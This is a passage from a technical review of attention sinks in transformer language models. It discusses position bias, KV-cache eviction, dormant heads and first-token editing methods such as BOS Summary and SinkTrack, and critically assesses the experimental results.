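Three tokens and two layers are enough to show this. In each layer, the first token keeps its own state, the second takes the average of two states and the third the average of three. After one layer, all three tokens contribute a third each to the last position. After two, their contributions are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, because the first token also arrives by way of the second. With H layers and a long prompt, the influence of a token a fraction x of the way through is proportional to

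$$\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln \frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

For two or more layers, this grows without limit towards the start of the prompt and falls to zero at the end. The calculation leaves out the residual stream, through which each position keeps its own state and adds to it. If every layer instead gives half the weight to a position's own state and half to the average, the three contributions become 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44. The last token has a direct route to the output, the first has many indirect ones, and the middle token has the least influence.

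Chowdhury checked the theory on Qwen2-0.5B, a small 24-layer model, by measuring how strongly the last position's final state responds to small changes in each input token. With random parameters, the measured curve had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the predicted one, and removing the position codes barely changed it. The trained model's curve was also U-shaped, with a peak about 1,000 times its lowest point, compared with 100 times before training.

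At that initial stage, no token receives a disproportionate attention weight. The start of a prompt can therefore have extra influence without an attention sink, which weakens the case that the first token is the source of position bias. But this influence does not explain the U-shaped attention weights that Hsieh and colleagues and Qiang and colleagues found in trained models, because in any single layer of the untrained model the last position attends equally to every document. Something learned must produce those weights. The tenfold deepening of the U during training could also have learned causes, and initial saliency could be one of them.

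Chowdhury goes further and describes the averaging as the true origin of attention sinks. Gu and colleagues' sigmoid experiment is hard to reconcile with this claim, because their models had a causal mask and many layers but developed no sinks. Chowdhury does not claim that the measure of influence predicts retrieval accuracy, or that training can't overcome the U-shaped pattern.

### Rival statements matter more than length

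Adding documents to a prompt lengthens it and adds statements that resemble the answer. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, separated these two changes. Each prompt contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code. The surrounding text was either neutral, such as random words or a repeated sentence, or made up of statements in the same form, some of which gave the river a different code.

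With neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time in prompts of up to 32,000 tokens. With competing statements, its accuracy was 11% to 21% in prompts of 8,000 tokens or more. In shorter prompts, across five models, accuracy depended on whether another statement named the same key. It was 97% to 100% when none did and 25% to 52% when at least one did. Statements that shared only the form of the answer did little harm, but Liu could not test this in the longer prompts, where another statement always named the same key.

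These results suggest that plausible wrong answers may cause some of the difficulty in multi-document tests that seems to come from length or position, since the distractors are usually documents retrieved for the same question. The results also make it less likely that Llama's collapse on padded SST-2 prompts was a general effect of length. However, Liu did find one kind of filler that lowered accuracy without adding competing content. Padding with blank space reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's MMLU score from 59.1% to 36.0% at about 4,000 tokens.

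Liu also measured the attention weight that eight retrieval heads placed on the correct statement. The logarithm of this weight explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how far the model's probability for the right answer fell, while the logarithm of prompt length explained 2% to 8%. Liu did not intervene on attention and describes the evidence as predictive, not causal. The measurement also doesn't distinguish attention lost to competing statements from attention lost to the first token.

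The first token can take a large share of attention. *FocuSFT* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) found that during ordinary fine-tuning on a long dialogue, five sink tokens received 30.1% of attention and the content of the context only 13.5%. But returning that attention to the context would not resolve a conflict between two statements in it. Suppose a head gives a correct statement and a contradictory one attention logits of 6 each, and gives the first token a logit of 4. The correct statement then receives 0.47 of the attention. Rescaling with γ = 0.5 raises this to 0.48, and removing the first token raises it to 0.50, but the contradictory statement always receives the same share.

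### Documents with first tokens of their own

Some systems process each document separately, store its key and value vectors, and join the stored vectors when a question arrives. This saves time when many questions use the same documents. But the first token of each document can attend only to itself during processing. Kiya and colleagues imposed the same condition on the sixteenth token of a text, and this was enough to turn that token into a strong sink in Llama-3.2-3B. A joined prompt is therefore likely to contain one sink per document, even if the documents begin with ordinary words.

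Suppose that every document begins with a BOS token at the same position code. These tokens then have identical keys and value vectors, so k of them together receive

$$\frac{k\,e^{s_0}}{k\,e^{s_0} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where j runs over the content tokens. This is the rescaling formula with γ = k. If a single BOS token would receive 80% of a head's attention, five of them receive 95%, and the share left for the documents drops from 20% to 4.8%. Joining the documents has the same effect in that head as rescaling the first token by a factor of five.

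Keeping only one of the identical tokens, or encoding every document after the same shared opening and storing that opening once, brings γ back to 1. Dropping the first token is riskier when it is an ordinary word, because the document then loses content along with its sink. A third option is to recompute the first few tokens of each document after joining, so that they attend to the earlier text as well as to themselves. This should weaken them as sinks in models like Llama-3.2-3B, but it might have less effect in Mistral-7B, where the sink depends more on the BOS token itself. None of these remedies restores the information that the documents' representations would have gained from one another if the model had read them in sequence.

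Joining separately encoded chunks adds extra sinks and also changes how evenly attention is spread. *APE* (2025) compares encoding 900 tokens in sequence with encoding them in five parallel chunks, with a shared 50-token prefix and query. The query's attention is spread more evenly over the 900 tokens when they are encoded in parallel. To sharpen it, *APE* lowers the attention temperature, dividing the context's logits by a number T below 1.

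Unlike rescaling, changing the temperature of the content tokens' logits changes how those tokens divide attention among themselves. It also changes the total attention they receive, because it alters L_i, their combined logit, which competes with the first token's. Suppose two content tokens have logits of 2 and 1 and the first token has a logit of 3, so the content receives 33% of the attention. Dividing the content logits by a temperature of 0.5 raises this to 76%. Subtracting 3 from all three logits beforehand leaves the original weights unchanged, but the same temperature change then lowers the content's share from 33% to 13%.

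*APE* compensates with a second factor below 1 that shrinks L_i towards zero. The temperature thus controls how attention is divided among the content tokens, while the second factor controls the balance between the whole context and the prefix. Only the second factor resembles rescaling the first token. Varying it while holding the temperature fixed would show how much of any change in accuracy comes from that balance.

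## Removing the first token or switching off the heads that attend to it

The key and value vectors of a long text take up memory, so a system that runs for hours has to discard some of them. In 2023, Xiao and colleagues tried keeping only the vectors of the most recent tokens and found that several models broke down as soon as the first tokens' vectors were discarded. Removing the first token altogether is a much stronger intervention than rescaling. Other researchers have left the token in place and switched off the heads that attend to it. Removing the token and switching off the heads can have opposite effects on what a head adds to the model's running state.

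### Evicting the first tokens from memory

When a model generates text, it caches the key and value vectors of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Xiao and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book with a cache of 1,024 tokens. When the cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens, the model's perplexity was 5,158, meaning it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5,158 equally likely tokens. When the cache held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40.

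They then varied the number of first tokens in four other models, keeping the size of each model's cache fixed:

| Perplexity on 400,000 tokens of books | No first tokens kept | One | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

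The damage differs greatly between models. Losing the first tokens made Llama-2-7B useless but less than doubled the perplexity of Pythia-12B and Falcon-7B. Keeping one token was enough for every model except Llama-2-7B, which needed about four. Xiao and colleagues suggest that Llama-2-7B needed more because of how its training data was prepared. Its developers added a start marker to each paragraph before cutting the text into chunks, so each chunk's first token was mostly random, and the model learned to use several early tokens as sinks.

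The StreamingLLM method keeps the first four tokens and a window of recent ones. With it, models processed texts of up to 4 million tokens without their predictions breaking down, although they could not use text they had discarded.

### Missing content or unfamiliar conditions

The main objection to removal experiments is that they put a model into states that did not occur in training. A collapse might therefore show only that the model fails when its attention weights shift suddenly, which is how Xiao and colleagues explain the collapse they observed.

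Two of their comparisons help to narrow down the cause. When they put four line breaks in place of Llama-2-13B's first four tokens, perplexity was 5.60, almost as good as with the original tokens. The model evidently didn't need the words it had lost. They also tried discarding all the old tokens and recomputing the vectors of the recent ones from scratch at each step, as if the window were the whole text. Perplexity stayed about as low as with StreamingLLM, although the original first tokens were gone. (Recomputing is slow, and StreamingLLM was up to 22 times faster.)

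Recomputing probably works because it turns the oldest token in the window into a new first token, which can attend only to itself. In an ordinary sliding cache, the oldest remaining token keeps the vectors computed when it could still attend to earlier text, so it has not become a sink. Kiya and colleagues' experiment with the sixteenth token supports this explanation.

The eviction results therefore show that some trained models depend on having a sink, whichever token serves as one. They don't show whether the sink does anything useful or the model has merely adapted to its presence.

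### The over-mixing theory

Barbero and colleagues argue that the sink is useful because it limits over-mixing. In a simplified transformer without a residual stream or nonlinear steps, the positions' states approach a common average exponentially fast as layers are added. A related problem can occur in more realistic models when a prompt ends with a repeated token, because the states of the last two positions can become almost identical as the preceding text grows.

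To measure mixing, Barbero and colleagues ask how much the final state at position i changes when the starting state of an earlier token j changes slightly. In the notation used here, with x for the running state and L for the number of layers, they prove that

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_i^{(L)}}{\partial x_j^{(0)}} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^L \sum_{\text{paths } j \to i} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{i\,k_{L-1}}\; \bar\alpha^{(L-1)}_{k_{L-1}\,k_{L-2}} \cdots\; \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1\,j}$$

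A path is a chain of positions, one for each layer, along which a change can travel from j to i. Each factor ᾱ is the attention weight between two consecutive positions in the chain, summed over the layer's heads, with an extra term for the residual stream if the path stays at the same position. The constant C limits how much any one layer can magnify a change. The change at position i is at most the sum, over all paths, of the product of each path's factors, multiplied by C once for each layer.

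Later tokens can't alter the first token's state, so no path from a content token can pass through it, and attention to it adds nothing to the sum. Suppose a model has ten layers with one head each. Without a sink, a position's factors over the content tokens add up to 2 in each layer, 1 from attention and 1 from the residual stream. Ignoring C, the paths from all content tokens to one position add up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If every head gives 80% of its attention to the first token, the factors add up to 1.2 in each layer and the paths add up to 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.

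This bound is an upper limit on the effect of a change, so lowering it does not necessarily reduce the effect itself. The proof also treats the attention weights as fixed, so the bound leaves out effects that spread through changes in attention. In a real model, changing a word alters queries and keys, which can redirect attention, as in Gemma 7B's apostrophe head.

### Changing one word in Gemma 7B

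Barbero and colleagues tested the idea on a paragraph about Shakespeare. They changed "greatest" to "best" in the phrase "greatest writer in the English language", which kept the number of tokens the same, and compared the model's states before and after the change at every position and layer. When they removed BOS from both versions, the change affected the other tokens' states much more. Attention in the heads they plotted also spread more evenly over the text.

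In a second test, Gemma had to add up longer and longer lists of numbers. The final-layer states stayed further from their average with BOS than without it, and this gap grew as the prompt got longer.

The over-mixing theory predicts both results, but neither is strong evidence for it. The first concerns only one word in one paragraph. More importantly, Gemma may malfunction without BOS. If the model depends on that token, removing it could make the model's states less distinct and more sensitive to small changes, whatever the sink was for. A fairer comparison would use models trained with and without sinks, such as Gu and colleagues' softmax and sigmoid models, each run under its normal conditions. If the theory is right, the effect of changing a word should spread further in the models without sinks, unless they limit mixing in some other way.

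### Habit and need

To control the training conditions, Barbero and colleagues trained their own models, with about 120 million parameters, on 30 billion tokens cut into chunks of 2,048. In some runs every chunk began with BOS, while in others almost any token could come first. Some models could attend to all earlier tokens in the chunk, and others only to those in the current document. The team then ran each model on 100 new texts with and without BOS.

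| How the model was trained | Sink rate with BOS → without, % | Validation loss with BOS → without |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chunk visible, first token varies | 65.10 → 65.15 | 2.69 → 2.70 |
| Whole chunk visible, BOS always first | 90.84 → 0.05 | 2.69 → 7.56 |
| Current document visible, BOS before each document | 83.33 → 50.24 | 2.67 → 2.68 |
| Current document visible, BOS always first | 90.56 → 0.00 | 2.67 → 7.78 |

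In the first row, the marker is the one that separated documents in training. Validation loss is the average of −log p over text outside the training data, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. A rise in loss from 2.69 to 7.56 raises perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900.

Removing BOS ruined the predictions of the models that had always had it in front, but worsened the other models' results by only 0.01. With BOS in place, all four models predicted text about equally well. The dependence on BOS therefore comes from training, and a model can perform just as well without developing it. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* likewise reports nearly equal HellaSwag scores for models trained with and without BOS.

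The sink rates suggest that how a sink forms depends on whether BOS always comes first in training. If the first token varies, the model has to learn to form a sink on whichever token comes first, so deleting BOS moves the sink to the next token. If BOS always comes first, the model can learn to form the sink from BOS itself, and never has to form one on another token. When Barbero and colleagues deleted BOS from the input of a model trained this way, no other token became a sink.

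Xiao and colleagues saw a similar contrast in two models of 160 million parameters, one trained on ordinary text and the other with a special sink token at the start of every sample. Evicting the first tokens gave the ordinary model a perplexity of 27.87 and the sink-token model a perplexity of 1,235. Keeping the sink token lowered the second model's perplexity to 18.01, while the ordinary model had to keep its first two tokens to reach 18.05. Training with a sink token therefore made the model easier to run on long streams but more sensitive to losing that token.

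These results partly answer the objection. The same deletion can be harmless or disastrous depending on the inputs the model was trained on, so a collapse alone is weak evidence about what the first token does. If BOS always came first in Gemma's training data, Gemma without BOS may be in much the same condition as the small models with a loss above 7.5.

It is harder to tell whether models need a sink at all, because every model that predicted well had one. Another model, which saw only the current document and was trained without BOS, had a sink rate of just 28.23% and a loss of 2.67. Among these small models, then, weaker sinks did not go with worse predictions. This is only mild evidence against the over-mixing theory, which predicts that larger models need stronger sinks.

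### Rescaling almost to zero

Rescaling can approach removal gradually, since a head with γ close to 0 attends almost as if the first token were absent. Han and colleagues found that with γ this low, the model often fell into loops, repeating a single answer, such as "True", without the explanation it normally added. They conclude that a model needs some minimum of attention to the first token to write stably. At very large γ, which leaves little attention for the content tokens, the model gave incomplete answers or failed to follow instructions.

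Han and colleagues describe these failures but do not measure how often they occurred or at what value of γ they began. Their accuracy scores may not reveal the problem, because a model that repeats a correct answer can still score well. The objection about unfamiliar conditions also applies fully at extreme values of γ. It is weaker for the moderate values that raised accuracy, since merely disturbing a model would be unlikely to improve it.

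### Switching off heads

If a head gives 98% of its attention to a first token whose value vector is close to zero, removing the token makes the head's output 50 times as large. Switching the head off by setting its output to zero changes almost nothing. If the first token's main role is to keep the outputs of such heads small, removing it should do far more harm than switching the heads off.

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* describes a head that fits this pattern, head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B. The head is dormant on Wikipedia text, where it attends mostly to the first token, and active on computer code from GitHub, where it attends to other tokens. Switching it off hardly affected the model's predictions on Wikipedia but made them much worse on the code.

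Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in their one-layer model, where switching off the attention head made copying worse than random guessing but didn't affect the model's other predictions. They chose the Llama head because the conditions that activate it are easy to interpret. They report that many other heads also vary with the type of text, but less clearly.

A model that still works after losing any one dormant head could fail after losing them all. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, therefore switched off many heads together in 14 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each MMLU prompt, they scored every head for inactivity, set the outputs of all heads past a threshold to zero, and recorded the model's answer. They compared 12 ways of scoring inactivity, including average attention to the first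 token.

| Heads switched off with MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original, % | Chosen by attention to the first token | Chosen by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56 | 17.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.01 | 10.97 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.42 | 8.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.25 | 7.54 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04 | 9.88 |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.61 | 12.18 |

On average, about an eighth of the heads were dispensable for a given prompt, but attention to the first token was a poor way to find them. The most reliable score was the average length of a head's output relative to that of the other heads in its layer. The right-hand column has some advantage because it uses the best of 11 scores for each model. But relative output length was the best score in eight of the 14 models, so this advantage probably explains only a small part of the difference.

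A head that attends heavily to the first token is evidently not always idle. Barbero and colleagues found that 46% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B gave the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average, far more than the 8.56% that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could switch off by this criterion. One likely reason is that a head can have a high average and still be active at a few positions. A head that gives all its attention to the first token at 95 positions and none at five others averages 0.95, but switching it off removes whatever it did at those five.

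In some models, the heads that rank highest on this score are not strong sinks. To select 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on MMLU prompts, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to set the threshold at an average weight of 0.077 on the first token. A head near that threshold gives more than nine-tenths of its attention to other tokens, so there is little reason to expect it to be inactive.

Switching off heads also puts a model into an unfamiliar state, but the disturbance is small if the heads' outputs were already small. The results are therefore easier to interpret than a collapse. If accuracy holds up, the model didn't need those outputs for the questions tested. It might still need them for other tasks, since the head in Llama 2 would have looked unnecessary if tested only on Wikipedia.

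### Influential heads that attend to the first token

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* seems at first to contradict the idea of dormant heads. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used copies of small Pythia models saved at many points in training to find the step at which a model first solved a task, such as completing a repeated string. They then inserted one head's attention weights from the copy just after that step into the copy just before it, leaving the rest of the earlier copy unchanged.

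Baherwani and colleagues ranked the heads by how much this changed the probability of the correct next token. Many of the top heads, especially early in training, were attention sinks. Because they were looking for interpretable patterns, they excluded such heads, using the criterion that a head's weight on the first token had risen at every position between the two copies. They do not report how many heads they excluded.

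The finding is compatible with dormancy because the experiment changes a head that still draws on the content tokens, not one that is already quiet. Moving some of the head's attention to the first token makes it quieter, which can improve the prediction if the head was adding unhelpful information. A head's effect on the answer can therefore shrink from large to very small as it learns to stay quiet.

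Another explanation is possible. The first token's value vector shrinks during training, so early on it may still be long enough for attention to the first token to add something useful directly. Switching off the same heads in the earlier copy would help distinguish the two explanations. If what matters is that the heads add little to the output, the probability of the correct token should rise by a similar amount.

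### Weakening the sink without removing the token

Deleting the first token removes its value vector, its position and its sink all at once. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, weakened the sink while leaving every token in place. GPT-2 adds a fixed vector, the query bias, to each head's queries. Ignoring a similar bias on the keys and the division by √d, the attention logit is

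$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i + b_Q) \cdot W_K x_j = W_Q x_i \cdot W_K x_j \;+\; b_Q \cdot W_K x_j$$

where W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys. The last term, which contains the query bias b_Q, depends only on the token that receives attention, so it raises or lowers that token's logit by the same amount for every query.

This term is unusually large for the first token. The feed-forward network in the first layer turns the code for position 0 into a vector with extreme values in three coordinates. The key matrix converts these into a key that points in nearly the same direction as the query bias. Every later position therefore starts with a strong tendency to attend to the first token, regardless of the rest of its query.

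Ran-Milo and colleagues tested changes to each part of this circuit on 300 texts of 40 tokens, a mix of film reviews, mathematical problems and code. In the unedited model, positions in the second half of a text gave the first token an average attention weight of 0.563 in layers 4 to 11.

| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first token, % of original |
|---|---|
| Set the query bias to zero | 44.7 |
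| Skip all feed-forward networks | 50.3 |
| Zero the three extreme coordinates in the key matrix | 65.2 |
| Zero three random coordinates in the key matrix | 100.0 |
| Swap the processed position signals of the first two tokens | 6.2 |
| Swap their raw position codes at the same point | 99.0 |
| Give the first token the second token's position code | 3.0 |
| Zero the first token's own embedding | 99.7 |

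Zeroing three random coordinates or swapping the raw codes left the sink almost intact. These controls show that not every disturbance of this size weakens the sink. Zeroing the token's embedding, the learned code for the word itself, shows that the sink does not depend on which word comes first. When the researchers transplanted the processed position signal, the sink moved to the position that received it. Skipping every feed-forward network is the hardest change to interpret because it disables so much else in the model.

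None of the three parts is necessary for sinks in general. Many models have no query bias, and other researchers have found sinks in transformers without feed-forward networks or without position codes. A change that removes the sink from one architecture may not remove it from another.

The variety of circuits shows that training reliably produces sinks, through whatever mechanisms the architecture allows. Ran-Milo and colleagues take this variety as a sign that sinks meet a structural need. But Gu and colleagues' sigmoid models did not form sinks, so language modelling itself does not seem to require them.

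The GPT-2 experiments measured attention, not prediction quality, so they explain how the sink forms but not what it contributes. They do suggest a better removal test, because setting the query bias to zero removes more than half of the attention to the first token without changing the text or its positions. One could compare the resulting rise in perplexity with the rise caused by an equally large change to the query bias that preserves the sink. The difference would be a fairer estimate of the sink's contribution to prediction than the collapse in performance caused by removing the first token.

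## Changing what the first token carries

Another group of experiments puts information about the prompt into the first token's running state to test whether the first token can pass information on to later positions. Rescaling instead changes how much of the first token a head reads.

The running state determines the first token's key as well as its value vector, so changing it can also change how much attention the token receives. In the layer just after the edit, the content tokens' states are still the same, and a head's output changes by

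$$o_i' - o_i = \alpha_{i0}\,(v_0' - v_0) + (\alpha_{i0}' - \alpha_{i0})(v_0' - r)$$

where primes mark values after the edit and r is the weighted average value vector of the content tokens. The first term is the effect of reading something new at the old weight. The second is the rescaling formula with the new value vector in place of the old one. A gain in accuracy could come from either.

### Opening one row of the causal mask

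BOS Summary, the method from Zhu and colleagues, lets the first token read the whole prompt at one layer. The model processes the prompt as usual up to a chosen layer. At that layer, the mask entries for the first token's query change from minus infinity to zero:

$$M_{0,j} = 0 \quad \text{for } j = 0, \dots, n-1$$

where n is the number of tokens in the prompt. The first token's head output is then a weighted average of all the prompt's value vectors instead of v_0 alone. This output goes into the first token's running state, from which later layers compute its keys and value vectors. Every other token keeps its usual mask, and so does the first token at every other layer. The model then generates its answer normally, with no new parameters and no extra work per generated token.

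Zhu and colleagues tested the method on two text models and four vision-language models, which read images as well as text. They used a separate set of questions to choose the layer for each model and benchmark, and kept the step-by-step prompt from their rerun of ZeroTuning. The text results below are word-overlap scores for QuAC (questions in a conversation about a passage) and accuracy for the other benchmarks.

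| Score, % | Direct answer | Step-by-step prompt | Step-by-step with BOS Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, RACE (reading) | 83.31 | 78.62 | 84.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LogiQA | 42.71 | 42.24 | 46.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MathQA | 31.76 | 61.24 | 64.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, QuAC | 51.60 | 42.69 | 48.73 |
| Gemma-3-12B, RACE (reading) | 86.34 | 86.25 | 86.78 |
| Gemma-3-12B, LogiQA | 58.52 | 58.22 | 60.34 |
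| Gemma-3-12B, MathQA | 32.63 | 70.05 | 77.29 |
| Gemma-3-12B, QuAC | 58.80 | 57.61 | 58.69 |

BOS Summary scored higher than the step-by-step prompt in all eight rows, but about three-fifths of Llama's gain came from RACE and QuAC, where asking for reasoning had lowered the score. Compared with answering directly, BOS Summary raised Llama's score by only 0.7 points on RACE and lowered it by 2.9 on QuAC. For direct answers to multiple-choice questions, Zhu and colleagues considered only the permitted labels, so the model could not give an unusable answer. It could give one after a chain of reasoning, and some of the recovery on RACE may come from fewer such answers. Two-thirds of Gemma's gain came from MathQA, where ZeroTuning showed a similar jump, so the MathQA gain may have little to do with the content of the first token.

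On images, the clearest gains were on MMStar, a general test, and M3CoT, which requires several steps of reasoning. All four models improved on both, by 1.4 to 2.9 points over the step-by-step prompt. Seven of these eight gains are smaller than the baseline's standard deviation over three runs, though their consistent direction is some reassurance. On POPE, which asks whether an object is in a picture, the changes ranged from −0.4 to +1.2 points. Gemma-3-4B did better there with a direct answer (83.94%) than with BOS Summary (82.76%).

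Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned three models on LogiQA and RACE, with and without the open mask row. The open row raised accuracy in all six comparisons, by 0.7 to 3.1 points. The objection about unfamiliar conditions applies less here, because the models could adapt to the edit during fine-tuning. However, the comparisons used a single random seed.

### Is the gain due to the summary or to a weaker sink?

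Zhu and colleagues used 500 MMStar questions to test whether the edited first token identified its prompt. They compared the first token's state in each prompt with the average state of the other tokens in every prompt and picked the closest match. At the best layer, the match came from the same prompt 68% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% by chance. The state therefore contained information about the prompt, but this test didn't measure whether later layers used it.

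The edit also weakened the sink, reducing the first token's share of attention in all five measured settings, by 2 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 52 in Qwen3-VL-8B. In the Gemma vision-language models, most of the attention it lost went to the image, whereas in Qwen3-VL almost all of it went to the question and instructions. Both terms of the equation above therefore changed, and Zhu and colleagues say their measurements do not separate the two effects. The size of the fall in attention does not predict the gain, since Llama's average score rose by 4.7 points over the step-by-step prompt and Qwen3-VL's by 1.4.

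Swapping the summaries between prompts would better separate the effect of the weaker sink from the effect of the content. Each prompt would run with a first-token state computed from a different prompt, so the sink would probably be about as weak, but the information would be wrong. The gain would survive the swap if it came from the weaker sink and disappear if it came from the content.

Zhu and colleagues report that accuracy was nearly flat over much of each model's depth, so selecting the layer probably contributed little to the results. But an edit at the last layer cannot affect the answer, because no later layer uses the changed state. Accuracy there should serve as the baseline for measuring the gain from editing an earlier layer, since the prompt and scoring are the same.

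### Injecting context into the first token

Liu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *SinkTrack*, tried three ways of storing context in the first token. The first replaced the token's stored value vector with an average of the prompt's embeddings or image features, and the model collapsed into meaningless text. Because the stored key was unchanged, the collapse is direct evidence that later tokens read the first token's value vector. It is weaker evidence about whether they can use information stored there. In many heads the original vector is very short, so a replacement of ordinary length, read at a weight of 0.8, would outweigh everything else the head reads. Testing a replacement of the same length as the original would show whether the vector's size or its content caused the collapse.

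The second version blended the average into the first token's running state, and the model no longer collapsed. Blending at every layer raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on M3CoT from 43.83% to 51.02%, and blending at every fifth layer raised it to 60.04%.

In the final version, SinkTrack, the first token attends to the context features at every fifth layer, while all other tokens attend as usual. Liu and colleagues initially averaged the features into one vector. A softmax over one vector gives it a weight of 1 whatever the query, so the attention they describe as adaptive could not select anything. They later supplied the full sequence of features, which made selection possible and helped with longer dialogues.

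| Accuracy, % | Direct answer | Step-by-step prompt | SinkTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SQuAD2.0 (some questions unanswerable) | 78.69 | 58.19 | 79.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, QuAC | 52.45 | 46.95 | 53.51 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, M3CoT | 39.20 | 44.11 | 66.94 |
| Gemma-3-12B, M3CoT | 41.90 | 60.32 | 60.57 |

The abstract's gain of 21.6 points on SQuAD2.0 is relative to the step-by-step prompt, and the gain over a direct answer is only 1.1 points. On M3CoT, SinkTrack beat both prompts by a wide margin, with a gain of 22.8 points, but most of that gain probably reflects a weak baseline. When Zhu and colleagues reran this comparison with a fixed answer format, the step-by-step prompt alone scored 62.99% and SinkTrack scored 62.68%. Their SinkTrack score differs from the original by about 4 points, while their baseline differs by about 19. As with ZeroTuning, intervening on the first token may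 have corrected a problem that a clearer prompt also corrects.

Unlike BOS Summary, SinkTrack barely changed how much attention the first token received. In Llama-3.1-8B, with a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, the first token's attention weight was 0.561 at the first generated token and 0.582 at the 1,024th. SinkTrack did change the first token's value vectors, so it comes closer than BOS Summary to changing only what heads read from that token. Its small gains over direct answers suggest that these vectors can carry some useful information, but not much.

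Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single vector can hold a limited amount of information. On QuAC, Llama's gain over direct answers was 5.3 points for the first turn of each dialogue, 2.5 points for the first three turns and 1.1 points for whole dialogues. This decline would be expected if a longer context had to fit into the same vector.

### Why OutRo found so little

*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (Yoo, Jang and Chung, 2026) had already tried relaxing the mask in models that take video, audio and text. Its method, OutRo, relaxes the mask for the sink token at one early layer. It also turns the head outputs at other positions towards the sink's value vector without changing their length. The full method raised accuracy by up to 2.2 points, but relaxing the mask alone raised it by only 0.1 to 0.3 points on two benchmarks with two models.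 In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, relaxing the mask once at layer 5 raised accuracy on AVHBench, a test of audio-visual hallucination, from 70.91% to 71.25%, but starting at layer 3 lowered it to 70.67%.

These results conflict with BOS Summary less than they appear to. AVHBench resembles POPE, on which BOS Summary also gained little, and its larger gains came on tasks that require several steps of reasoning. Video prompts are also long, more than 11,000 tokens in one of Yoo and colleagues' examples, so a single vector has to summarise far more. Finally, Yoo and colleagues fixed one layer per model, whereas Zhu and colleagues chose one for each benchmark.

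The methods may also edit different tokens at different stages. Yoo and colleagues locate the sink by its massive activations, and in Qwen2.5-Omni it is at index 2, not the first position. They can edit it only once those activations exist, and by then the rescaling before each layer greatly shrinks any added content. If the activations were as large as those Sun and colleagues measured in Llama 2 7B, the rescaling would divide that content by about 46. Consistent with this, Yoo and colleagues found that the sink token's head outputs were almost identical with and without the relaxed mask.

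BOS Summary can act at any layer, including those before massive activations form. An early edit might prevent them from forming, which would both make room for content and weaken the sink. Zhu and colleagues measured how much the first token's state varied between prompts, relative to the length of its average state. In Qwen2.5-VL this ratio rose to about the level of an ordinary token, which supports the explanation, because the ratio would have stayed tiny if huge constant values had still dominated the state. However, accuracy was nearly flat across layers, which counts against the explanation, because late edits should have had much less effect than early ones. Zhu and colleagues did not run OutRo, which would have needed adapting to their models, so no experiment has compared BOS Summary and OutRo under the same conditions. Applying BOS Summary before and after the massive activations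 appear, on the same questions, would test the explanation.

### Which sinks can carry information about the prompt?

The experiments with edited first tokens show that the content of the first position affects later tokens. An ordinary BOS token still can't carry information about the prompt, because the causal mask prevents it from attending to the tokens after it. In the unmodified Qwen models, Zhu and colleagues found that the first token's state hardly varied between prompts.

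Yoo and colleagues nevertheless describe the sink's value vector as a "global signal", and Zhu and colleagues cite them for the claim that sinks encode structured, global information. The claim is sound if "global" means that the same vector reaches every later position and "structured" means that its direction matters, but even a constant vector can meet both conditions. When Yoo and colleagues turned Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's head outputs towards the sink's value vector, average accuracy rose by 0.4 to 0.9 points on four benchmarks. Turning them towards the value vector of a random video, audio or text token instead lowered it by 2.6 to 10.5 points. Qiang and colleagues' experiment with the first token's value vector lacked this kind of control. The comparison suggests that the direction of the sink's value vector is special, but gives no reason to think that the vector summarises the prompt.

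Yoo and colleagues also removed heads one at a time. Two of the heads each gave the sink more than 0.75 of their attention. Removing one raised accuracy on AVHBench by 1.4 points, while removing the other lowered it by 3.9 points. Yoo and colleagues infer that sink value vectors encode functional information. But each head gave up to a quarter of its attention to other tokens, and information from those tokens could explain the difference.

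A sink later in the prompt could carry information, because it can attend to the text before it. Sun and colleagues found massive activations on full stops, commas and words such as "and" and "of" in several models, including Mistral-7B. In Llama 2 7B, replacing all the massive activations with their averages, including those on the first full stop or line break, did not change perplexity on Wikipedia text, which stayed at 5.47. So the model did not need any information about the text from those few values. The test did not fix the rest of a delimiter's state, which could still carry information.

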